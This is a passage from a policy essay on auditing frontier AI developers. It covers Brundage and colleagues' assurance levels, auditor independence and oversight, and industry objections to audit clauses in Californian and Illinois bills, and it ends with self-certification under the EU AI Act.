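| **AAL-1: limited** | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents | Most of the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Already |
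| **AAL-2: moderate** | Months; partial view of models' internal workings; logs, incident records and interviews across departments | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
| **AAL-3: high** | Several years; full view of all models; authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027, with prompt investment |
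| **AAL-4: very high** | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | That nobody has found a completely new way to cheat or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027, with prompt investment |

Suppose a developer claims that every model its staff use has passed a test of whether it would help with cyberattacks. At AAL-1, the auditor would test one of the models and read the company's written policy, but would accept the company's list of models. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests and ask staff whether they follow the policy, but could still miss a model the company had deliberately left off the list. At AAL-3, the auditor would compare the company's records of computing use with the list, and a large training run that matched no listed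 model would stand out. AAL-4 is for readers of the audit who suspect the company has falsified those records too. Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

"Frontier AI Auditing" recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits, but acknowledges that some professions would not call such a limited review an audit.

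AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible when the paper was written. The main obstacle is completeness. An auditor has to establish that nothing important is missing, and important things can be very small. An employee can switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model's weights out of the building on a USB stick. Some of the proposed remedies are simple, such as rewards for whistleblowers, or embedded auditors with about the same access as ordinary staff. Others need more research. A company could use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, to prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but these proofs still take too much computation to be practical at this scale.

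Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For a company just above SB 53's revenue threshold of $500 million, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2 percent of annual revenue, not counting the time its own staff spent on it. So the fee is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the companies these laws cover.

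The scheme's main advantage is that it makes weak audits easy to recognize. A company could not easily present three weeks of testing as proof that it has no hidden models if the report had "AAL-1" on the cover. But the level describes only the depth of the investigation, not whether the findings were good, so a careless buyer could easily mistake a high level for a good result.

### Findings that expire

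Unlike a financial audit, which covers a year that has already ended, an AI audit covers a product that may change next week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want every finding to state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of those conditions changes materially, the finding should be flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it again.

Checks would be more frequent in areas that change faster. Auditors would review areas that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a separate review, and software would continuously monitor the behaviour of models in use.

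It is hard to decide which changes to an AI system should cancel an audit finding. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what is material, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI. No finding would last if every small update cancelled it, but letting the company decide which updates matter would return some of the control that the audit was supposed to take away.

### Auditing the auditors

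Somebody also has to check the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The AI body would set standards, inspect audits, and fine bad auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor repeat it with the same access. The government would approve the standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries. Many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to keep the industry from capturing it.

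Raji and colleagues had recommended a similar board in 2022. They compared 13 American audit and inspection schemes, covering everything from children's products to nursing homes. In every scheme where the audited company chose and paid a third-party auditor, an official body had to accredit the auditor first. An AI law that lets developers hire any auditor they like is unusual by that standard.

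### Independence, skill and consequences

The argument's fourth step assumes that an independent, competent auditor is available and that the audit report will have an effect, but neither is guaranteed.

Independence is hard to achieve in an industry with so few companies. A common guideline in other fields is that no client should provide more than 10 or 15 percent of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay under 15 percent, and there may not be that many willing to hire it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to be higher for AI, which would leave auditors more dependent on each client than in other professions. Many of the best-qualified experts also own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly, but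 would let other team members keep theirs if they disclose them. They also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that don't rely on the audited company.

Skilled auditors are scarce too. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised organisations and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. They hope to recruit academics and to have large professional firms work with small specialist ones, but they recognise that a sudden legal duty could encourage auditors to churn out poor work.

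Even skilled and independent evaluators can fail to measure something important. Raji and colleagues give the example of NIST, which regularly tested commercial facial-recognition software but for years did not measure how accuracy differed between demographic groups. When it did so in 2019, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Academic researchers had drawn attention to the problem first, which is one reason to protect outside researchers as well as appoint auditors.

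A company can undermine an audit without refusing access. Raji and colleagues cite a study of audits in which the accounting firm PwC missed major violations, partly because managers at the audited sites had screened the information and interviews beforehand. The higher assurance levels address this by letting auditors choose what to examine, which AAL-1 mostly does not do.

An audit report doesn't compel anyone to act. Brundage and colleagues write that safety requires adequate standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies are doing so. Audits mainly supply the evidence, so the incentives have to come from regulators, courts, insurers or customers. Raji and colleagues go further and conclude that audits alone are unlikely to make companies accountable.

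### Audits against a weak policy

The most serious gap is that the SB 53 audit clause, like any audit that uses only the company's own policy, would have allowed a clean report on a company that kept to a weak policy. A stricter company that narrowly missed an ambitious target would get a worse report. This is a practical problem, as Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' policies often set a very high bar for what counts as an unacceptable risk and describe safeguards in vague terms.

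A company can also choose a respectable standard that leaves out the main problem. Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition, claimed to be 100 percent accurate across demographic groups under a method from the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the main complaint against the company, about how it had obtained people's photographs.

Brundage and colleagues reply that each audit should check a company against the law and the industry's best practices, including informal ones, as well as the company's own claims. An auditor could then report that a company had followed its policy but that the policy fell well below its competitors' practices. Brundage and colleagues also want disclosure rules that force companies to make specific claims.

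The reply is right in principle, but it depends on standards that mostly don't exist yet. Its proponents concede that no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing frontier AI. Until they do, "best practice" will partly mean whatever the auditor thinks it means, and a company that dislikes the result can fairly object that it broke no rule. Comparing a company with its competitors also helps little if the whole industry is careless.

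They discuss, without endorsing, a proposal for governments to set a maximum level of risk in certain areas and let private bodies work out how to keep companies below it. That would give auditors a firmer standard to measure against. It would also require legislators to decide how much risk is acceptable, which they have avoided in bills that only tell developers to write and follow a policy.

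## The case for leaving audits out

Two groups that otherwise agree on little want audit duties kept out of AI law. Technology trade associations argue that a mandate is premature, because the standards and auditors it depends on don't exist yet. Some researchers and campaigners argue that audits make weak rules look respectable, and would rather have strict limits and public enforcement.

Two trade-association letters from the seven weeks when SB 53 had an audit clause help explain why the clause was removed. On 12 August 2025 the Consumer Technology Association (2025) told Governor Newsom that it had major concerns about the clause, and also criticised the audits in New York's RAISE Act. Nine days later the Business Software Alliance's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) called the audit premature. The letters show that parts of the industry objected to the audit itself, but not that these objections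 led to its removal.

An association's position doesn't reliably show what each member wants. The Business Software Alliance's members included OpenAI, which backed Illinois's audit law a year later, and EY, an accounting firm that could sell such audits.

### No agreed standard

Illinois's SB 315 requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Governor JB Pritzker to veto the bill, partly because there were no broadly recognised standards for certifying AI auditors (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). NetChoice (2026), another trade association, testified that companies cannot comply with auditing standards that nobody has written.

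The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, describes the same problem in milder terms. It says that assessors design their tests differently and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. Two competent assessors could therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

The reply is that the Illinois audit doesn't need a standard for safe models. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the auditor checks whether a developer followed its own published framework, and does not judge the model's abilities or whether the safeguards are adequate. The auditor needs release dates and test records to check whether the company ran the tests it promised, and accountants already do similar work.

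This answers the objection by making the audit less ambitious, but it works only where the company has promised something definite. For example, the NYU Stern center quotes one developer's commitment that it "may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that commitment broken, because it doesn't require the developer to do anything.

### Too few auditors

Supporters of the Illinois law admit that there is a shortage of auditors. In a July 2026 Chicago Tribune column, which also appeared in The Korea Times as *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, describe the law as ordering an audit from a profession that does not exist. The law requires auditors to demonstrate competence and forbids them from sharing a financial interest with the developer, but it sets up no licence, register or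 disciplinary board.

The column compares the likely auditors. Large accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a stated set of controls, but they would have to build expertise on frontier models into their methods. Specialist AI evaluators have that expertise, but they test models and do not usually certify compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers. The Malackowskis think the law rules out evaluators with such relationships, but that reading may be too strict because a research relationship need not involve a shared financial interest.

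They nevertheless conclude that "None of this is a flaw in the law". Illinois developers do not need an audit until 2028, so auditors have time to prepare. The objection applies more strongly to Massachusetts bill H 5227, which CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed in July. The bill would require audits from January 2027, or 90 days after a developer first crosses the threshold. A company could easily spend 90 days negotiating what the auditor may see.

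CCIA wanted Illinois to copy Virginia, which ordered a study before deciding anything. Virginia's technology department must examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist, what standards are available, and whether the state could license and oversee private verifiers. These are sensible questions, but more time would not satisfy every opponent. In 2025 the Business Software Alliance objected to an audit duty that was more than four years away, because it was unclear whether auditors would be ready even then.

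### Secrets and security

To be useful, an auditor needs access to valuable information, which the auditor could then leak. The alliance's letter on SB 53 lists trade secrets, customers' personal information, and the security of the AI system as being at risk. The alliance also objects that the auditor would send the Attorney General a summary with no protection for confidential information. It seems to overlook that the bill exempts those summaries from the public records law, although an exemption does not prevent a leak.

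In the same letter, the alliance objects to publishing detailed safety protocols because they could guide attackers. That danger is also one of the main arguments for confidential audits. Because the alliance also opposes outside review, the only remaining check is a company's own assessment, which the alliance recommends in the form of internal impact assessments and NIST's voluntary risk-management framework.

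Precautions like those that Brundage and colleagues propose reduce the danger of exposing sensitive information, and Illinois legislators amended SB 315 to require protection for proprietary data. But more thorough audits still expose more of this information, however good the auditors are. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an outsider may be unable to repeat a company's tests exactly without seeing sensitive techniques or using infrastructure that the company cannot safely share.

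### Cost and delay

NetChoice also argued that money spent on compliance can't be used to improve AI or make it safer, and that unclear costs would drive investors and researchers out of Illinois. It warned of disproportionate harm to startups. Its testimony included no estimate of an audit's cost.

The argument that audits would burden startups mostly does not apply to SB 315. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audit requirement covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the preceding year. The fees that Brundage and colleagues estimate would be small for companies of that size. The audit is also annual, so it need not delay any particular release, whereas the certificate in an early version of SB 1047 could have done so.

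Audit costs matter more for high-risk systems, because a law on them can reach many small organisations. A 2025 amendment to SB 503, a Californian bill on AI in health care, added third-party audits, and the Consumer Technology Association warned that the expense would burden small healthcare providers most. A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) called the auditor requirements in AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, unworkable and unnecessary. A rural clinic that buys one diagnostic tool cannot spread the price of an audit over $500 million of revenue. A single audit at the vendor would be cheaper, but it would show less about how well the tool works on the clinic's own patients.

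Several states could also require slightly different audits of the same company. This is an argument for a common standard or a federal law, and the trade associations often present it that way.

### Judgement and liability

NetChoice's most substantial objection concerns terms in the bill that an auditor would have to interpret. In its testimony, NetChoice described a ban on releasing a model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and asked whether a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01 percent. The bill also referred to AI acting without "meaningful human oversight", and NetChoice asked whether a person would have to review every decision or every tenth one. It argued that, with penalties of up to $3 million, an auditor's personal view could create legal trouble for a company, and that the audit would be "theater".

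Laws often use words such as "reasonable" and leave courts to work out what they mean. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act, so the auditor would not impose the penalty. More importantly, removing the audit would not make the duty clearer, because the company would still have to decide whether a risk was unreasonable, and the Attorney General could still disagree.

An audit does change the company's position in one way, because it puts an outsider's doubts in writing. Legislators could limit the auditor to factual questions, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised. They could also answer NetChoice's question directly by setting numerical limits.

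### Audits as evidence in court

Even a voluntary audit can have legal effects. SB 813, a 2026 California bill on private verifiers, provided that an audit done to an identified standard would be relevant in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. The Business Software Alliance objected, in *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), that companies would feel obliged to buy audits as a defence. It wanted the bill to say that the lack of an audit could not by itself establish negligence.

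*Fairness Audits as Theater*, an ICLR Blogposts essay on tests for bias, raises the opposite worry, that a company can present an audit as proof that it took due care and so escape further scrutiny. Both worries are reasonable, because a clean report helps the company defend itself in court, while a report full of ignored warnings helps the person suing. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to order a narrow audit, and its auditor has a reason to write vaguely.

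Legislators could keep audit reports out of court to encourage candour, but injured people would lose what might be their best evidence. Legislators could instead protect companies that fix the problems an auditor finds. Better auditors would not solve the problem of candour and might make it worse, because courts would give their reports more weight.

### Audit-washing

Critics who distrust audits themselves cite outside reviews that changed little. Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022) uses "audit-washing" to mean an inadequate audit that gives false assurance about a problematic or illegal practice.

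One of their examples closely resembles the audits in recent AI bills. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to get an outside assessment of its privacy programme. The assessment measures the company against its own goals. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance. In the same period it lost several court rulings, including some that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessor could have been right that Google met its own goals, and a reader could still have drawn the wrong conclusion about its conduct.

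In their other main example, the auditors were independent and critical. Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018. The final report, published in July 2020, described some of the company's decisions as significant setbacks for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would not make every change the auditors wanted, and nothing obliged it to. Rashad Robinson, president of the campaign group Color of Change, called the recommendations "a road map without a vehicle".

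Goodman and Tréhu do not conclude that legislators should abandon audits. They want a law to settle who does the audit, what it covers, why it takes place and which standards apply. The AI Now Institute's *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023) goes further and treats reliance on audits as a mistake in strategy. AI Now, a research institute critical of the technology industry, makes three main charges:

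- Audits regulate procedure. A company can treat them as a cost of doing business and leave its products and business model alone.
- They usually ask whether a system works as intended, and seldom whether anyone should use it for that purpose at all.
- They leave the policing of very rich companies to researchers and affected communities with few resources.

AI Now also argued that the industry was taking the lead in auditing to shape it. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others had produced their own audit tools. In 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce told Congress that prescriptive regulation was premature and that business supported voluntary frameworks.

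Trade associations worked hard in 2025 and 2026 to remove audits from bills, which complicates that account. If audits were simply a comfortable substitute for regulation, the associations would have had little reason to oppose them. But the audits they opposed were compulsory, while the industry enthusiasm AI Now cites was mostly for voluntary ones. Anthropic and OpenAI also supported the Illinois law, which has auditors check developers against frameworks the developers write themselves. AI Now would expect a large company to find that kind of duty tolerable.

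The criticism has continued. *Fairness Audits as Theater* argues that an auditor paid by the company can choose among conflicting measures of fairness to find ones the product will pass. Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the White House accord still leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

### What these critics want instead

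The AI Now Institute prefers "bright-line" rules, which forbid a practice outright instead of requiring a company to study it. It contrasts broad audits with investigations by public authorities, such as the Australian competition regulator's examination of the travel website Trivago. Investigators in such cases asked whether a company had broken a clearly stated rule, and they usually had evidence besides the algorithm, including testimony from executives. The institute's staff have also called for stronger use of competition law.

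*Fairness Audits as Theater* puts more weight on the people a system affects. They would have the right to know about an automated decision, to challenge it before a human who can reverse it, and to get compensation or a change in the system if it harmed them. The essay also suggests tripwires. For instance, a company would need a written justification to use an algorithm whose false-positive rate for one group was more than 20 percent above the rate for others.

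Such rules would work best where the forbidden thing is easy to recognise. An inspector can find out fairly quickly whether a shop is using facial recognition on its customers. A limit on the chance that a model will help cause mass casualties is much harder to enforce, because someone has to measure that chance, and regulators also lack the standards that the trade associations complain are missing. Compensation after the event also does little when the harm is too large for any company to pay for. The critics' proposals therefore suit high-risk uses such as hiring better than catastrophic risks from frontier models.

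The case for leaving audits out also assumes that audits take the place of stronger rules. In California and New York, legislators removed the audit requirement without adding anything stronger, and they lowered the penalties in the same rounds of amendments. This suggests that audits and strict rules tend to be kept or dropped together, depending on how much influence the industry has over a bill. However, two bills are too few to rule out a slower effect, in which legislators pass an audit law, feel they have dealt with the problem, and don't pass stronger rules later.

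Someone who accepts much of this criticism could still want audits if the state set the rules and supervised the auditors. Farley and Lansang (2025), in a note for a Harvard law journal, propose combining a government mandate, professional auditors, established standards and public oversight.

### What time would fix

Experience with audits should gradually ease the lack of methods and the shortage of auditors, and lower the cost of repeating the same work. It would not settle how much risk a law permits, which is for legislators to decide, or remove the conflicts over secrets and lawsuits.

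Mature standards would not end audit-washing either. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) examines audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates whether a person's DNA is present in a mixed sample from a crime scene. This field has an auditing standard, but some audits can be read as complying with it without achieving what its creators intended, and the standard then lends credibility to a poor audit. The paper cites similar findings about New York City's law on hiring tools, under which an audit can meet every legal requirement and still be an incomplete check for bias.

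Some people who do this work are also wary of relying on standards. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 professionals and experts in AI assurance and related fields. The interviewees broadly agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each and about who should certify them. Some welcomed standards for the consistency they bring, while others found that standards limited what an assessor looked at.

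### Whether a mandate creates its own profession

The argument about timing can easily become circular. Companies say they cannot buy audits until there are qualified auditors, but few people will train as auditors until companies have to buy them.

In a 2025 letter, the Business Software Alliance opposed an audit mandate because the profession lacked standards and recognised ways to choose a competent firm. In an August 2026 letter, it opposed SB 813, under which California would have set requirements for verifiers and registered those that met them, while keeping audits voluntary. It argued that the bill was premature because the state had no general audit requirement and had not decided which uses of AI needed one. Each objection is reasonable alone, but together they mean that a state cannot require audits until auditors have standards, and cannot set those standards until it has decided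 which audits to require. In September 2026, Newsom signed laws creating a framework for private verifiers.

The alliance proposes waiting for international bodies to write the standards and using existing accreditation systems. One international committee has already published more than 20 AI standards. The alliance's approach would avoid a separate system in every state, but the timetable would depend on bodies that work by consensus, and the European standards meant to support the AI Act have already run late.

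Voluntary demand has so far been slow to produce an AI auditing profession. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) quotes Meredith Whittaker, then at AI Now, calling AI auditing "an aspirational category". Trade associations still described it in much the same way four years later. Most of the participants Groves and colleagues describe saw regulation as a significant driver of the profession's development, though they also expected market forces to help.

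An audit mandate may also change how developers keep records. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes an audit from auditability, the design features and internal processes that make a reliable audit possible. A company that expects no outsider to read its test logs has little reason to preserve them in a form outsiders can follow.

History only partly supports this argument. The Malackowskis compare AI auditing with Underwriters Laboratories, the product-testing organisation that an insurance investigator started in Chicago in 1894, when electrical wiring was burning down buildings. They also cite the Chicago Board of Trade's grain grading and the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Only the securities laws involved a government mandate. The other two arose because insurers and traders needed reliable information to do business.

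Insurers might play that part again, but they face their own circular problem. An article in Fortune (2026) supporting a federal verification bill, the FRONTIER Act, argues that insurers cannot easily cover catastrophic AI risks because they lack trusted outside assessments. Political pressure has worked faster. The six companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire auditors even though no statute requires it.

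Demand will therefore probably produce firms calling themselves AI auditors. Their quality will depend on who can keep incompetent firms out. Discussing the accord in *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry rules, as the Malackowskis' company would gain from a larger market, but her question is still a good one. New York City's experience suggests that firms will supply whatever kind of audit the law accepts.

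Legislators can set a date for audits to begin, as Illinois did, or delay the requirement until the necessary institutions exist, as NetChoice proposed. A fixed date risks a rush of poor audits, while an open-ended condition gives opponents a reason to keep the institutions from ever being ready. Setting a date far enough ahead, and having a public body set standards and approve auditors before then, would reduce both risks. Illinois has set a date but has no such body. The NYU Stern center suggests that the state's emergency management agency could at least publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves before the first ones are due in 2028.

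## Self-certification under the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a high-risk system to complete a conformity assessment before selling the system, but most providers do the assessment themselves and then sign a declaration that the system passed. The EU settled on this approach when it doubted that enough auditors existed. American legislators with the same doubt usually dropped the audit or delayed it.

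Nobody has yet had to sign a self-certification under the AI Act's high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 at the earliest. Evidence on how well self-certification works therefore has to come from aircraft, household appliances and other products whose makers have helped certify them.

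### Who assesses which system

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act for two reasons. The first is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The second is that it is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, and those laws require a third party to check the product. Annex I includes laws on toys, lifts and medical devices.

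Article 43 determines who does the assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43*, a page of its online guide to the Act, gives the rules for Annex III. The 2026 regulation has rewritten the rules for products.

| System | Who assesses it | What the assessor examines | Later checks by the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Annex III uses other than biometrics** | The provider | Its own quality management and technical documentation | None, unless the system changes substantially |
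| **Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied** | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | The same | Only if a notified body did the work |
| **Biometrics, standards missing or partly applied** | A notified body | The same | Regular surveillance |
| **Regulated products** | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body | The product law's requirements and those of the AI Act | Surveillance of quality management |

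Software that sorts job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps the police assess suspects falls in the top row.

A provider can also conclude that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that a system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment without materially influencing the decision. The provider makes that judgement itself, documents it, and registers the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement, which would have left outsiders without a list of the companies that had exempted themselves. Parliament and the Council kept the requirement in a simpler form, according to the law firm Cooley.

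### What the provider checks and signs

Internal control, the procedure in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VI*, takes up less than a page. The provider has to:

- verify that its quality management system meets Article 17 of the Act;
- examine the technical documentation and assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk AI;
- verify that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring of the system after sale, are consistent with that documentation.

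The requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, the quality of training and test data, documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The quality management system is the company's written set of procedures for meeting them. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form.

The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity for each system. The European Commission's *Article 47* requires the provider to keep the declaration for 10 years, keep it accurate and show it to authorities on request. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 5 EU Declaration of Conformity* lists the contents, which include the name and type of the system, the provider's name and address, a statement that the system complies with the Act, and a statement that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. The provider can then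 apply the CE mark, which buyers know from other products such as toys. The technical documentation stays in the provider's files unless an authority asks for it.

The hiring-software vendor in the earlier example would probably be in breach if it looked only at its overall error rate, because the Act requires providers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. But an employee of the vendor decides whether that examination was good enough, and nobody else has to check it before the product goes on sale.

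Jacobs and colleagues are more worried about what happens afterwards. Annex VI requires the provider to assess its quality management once, whereas a notified body must come back and check. The provider must keep monitoring the system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. However, if a system continues to learn after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the outset don't count as substantial. They argue that a one-time inspection reveals little about a system that keeps changing or whose workings are opaque, because so much depends on how the company responds when the behaviour shifts. All four work for Germany's accreditation body, which approves outside assessors and so has some interest in there being more outside assessment, but their point about timing still holds.

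### If the declaration is false

A provider that breaches its duties under the Act can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (activeMind.legal reproduces the provision). The fine for giving authorities or a notified body incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request is up to €7.5 million or 1 percent of turnover (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* has the amended text). Authorities can also inspect the system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

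For smaller companies, the maximum fine is whichever figure is lower, and the European Union's 2026 regulation extended this treatment to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized businesses. A hiring-software vendor in that class with a turnover of €60 million would face a maximum fine of €1.8 million for breaching its provider duties. If its managers think there is a one-in-twenty chance that anyone will ever check, the expected fine is at most €90,000, which could easily be less than the cost of fixing a serious fault and retesting the software.

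Product liability is a deterrent in addition to fines. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the CE mark does not protect a company from it, so an injured customer can still sue.

High-risk AI only partly meets Carnahan and Phelps's conditions for relying on suppliers' declarations. The consequences of failure are high almost by definition. Penalties exist, at least in law. Withdrawal is easier than for a household appliance, since a provider can often switch off software it hosts itself, but this doesn't reverse decisions already made, such as the rejection of a job applicant. The case for self-certification therefore depends heavily on whether someone detects faults quickly.

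### Biometric systems

Biometrics are the only Annex III use for which the Act can require a notified body. The 2026 regulation lists three types of biometric system: remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance), biometric categorisation and emotion recognition.

If the provider has fully applied the harmonised standards, or substitute specifications issued by the Commission, it may choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists, if it applied a standard only in part, or if it did not apply available specifications. When the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, the provider must use a notified body for the restricted part.

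The rule for biometrics is nearly the reverse of the American argument about standards. Trade associations in California and Illinois argued that legislators should not require outside checks until standards exist. Under the European rule, a provider of biometric systems needs an outside check when standards are missing and may check itself once they are complete. This makes some sense, because a company that measures itself against a detailed standard has less room to judge itself leniently than one that has to interpret a phrase like "appropriate level of accuracy". But a hiring-software vendor may certify itself against the text of the law alone, even if no standard exists, and it is hard to see why the reasoning should apply to face recognition and not to hiring.

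Under Annex VII, the notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation, and later carries out surveillance that can include further tests of the system. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text of the law, requires the notified body to be independent of the provider and its competitors, and bars it from selling consultancy that would compromise its judgement. Its certificates for Annex III systems last at most four years before renewal, and it must suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate if the system stops complying and the provider doesn't fix the problem in time.

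The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. The market surveillance authority acts as the notified body for systems intended for police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions. Certification by an outside body does not guarantee that a product is safe, as the European scandal over faulty breast implants showed.

### AI inside regulated products

Product law requires third-party checks more often, though not because of the AI. A component counts as high-risk only if the product already needed such a check, so a manufacturer who adds AI to a product that didn't need one usually still doesn't need one. Jacobs and colleagues consider this a critical limitation because the AI may be what makes the product dangerous.

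Some product laws fill this gap by requiring third-party assessment. The EU's Machinery Regulation does so for machines in which self-evolving machine learning performs a safety function. Under medical-device law, however, makers of most custom-made devices don't need a third-party assessment, even when the device belongs to a high-risk class. The AI in those devices therefore falls outside all of the Act's high-risk requirements, including the duty to self-certify.

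Many product procedures were also designed for physical goods. Some examine a sample of the product but not how the company manages quality. The Commission's 2025 proposal would have added an assessment of quality management but removed the guaranteed examination of the AI system's technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, in some cases, an assessor could then approve the company's procedures without testing the system. The final regulation requires both the quality management assessment and the documentation examination, and adds surveillance of quality management.

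The regulation gives manufacturers one thing they wanted by making clear that they need not choose a third-party procedure merely because a product contains high-risk AI. If the product law lets a manufacturer avoid the third party by following harmonised standards, it can still do so, provided it also follows standards or specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

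### Why the Act relies on providers

In Recital 125 of the Act, the legislators explained why they limited third-party assessment "at least in an initial phase". They accepted that the complexity and risks of high-risk AI make such assessment important, but professional certifiers had experience in product safety, and other AI systems pose different kinds of risk. For example, a laboratory that tests electrical appliances for fire risk may not know how to test a credit score for fairness.

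The legislators based this argument on who was available to do the checking, and did not claim that providers would assess themselves as well as an outsider would.

The EU's data protection authorities had objected to self-certification three years before the Act became law. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In a joint opinion on the Commission's first draft, EDPB and EDPS (2021) asked for third-party assessment before sale to be the general rule for high-risk AI. They admitted that data protection law has no such requirement, but wanted the Act to go further because the risks of AI were "yet to be fully understood". They also thought outside assessment would increase legal certainty and confidence in the systems.

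They also wanted a third party to audit compliance with data protection law before a product could carry the CE mark. They wanted ways to investigate the full source code of systems used in public services or critical infrastructure. They noted that a provider cannot foresee every use of its system, so the organisation using it should make its own, more specific assessment, no matter who has checked the provider.

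Both sides recognized that experience was lacking. The legislators concluded that outsiders weren't ready to judge these systems, while the data protection authorities concluded that nobody should take the provider's word. The legislators were probably right about capacity in the short term, because requiring providers to use notified bodies that didn't exist would have kept legal products off the market or produced careless certificates. But that is a reason to delay outside assessment, and the Act sets no end date for self-assessment.

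Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure, or parts of it, to the other seven areas of Annex III. The Commission could, for instance, leave the first assessment to the provider and require a notified body only for the later surveillance. It must take into account how effective internal control has been at preventing or minimising risks, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Parliament or the Council can block the change within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

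The Commission's delegated power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission must report on its delegated powers nine months before the five years end, around November 2028. Providers will have been certifying themselves for only about 11 months by then, and a faulty self-assessment goes unnoticed until an incident, a complaint or an inspection exposes it, so there may be little evidence of how effective self-certification is. The condition about capacity also has the same circularity as the American audit bills.

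### What the 2026 regulation changed

The regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reasons were delays in the technical standards and in setting up the national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

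Even self-certification had to wait for standards, because a company checking itself also needs to know what to check against. The EU therefore faced the same problem that trade associations had raised against audits in America, despite having no external audit.

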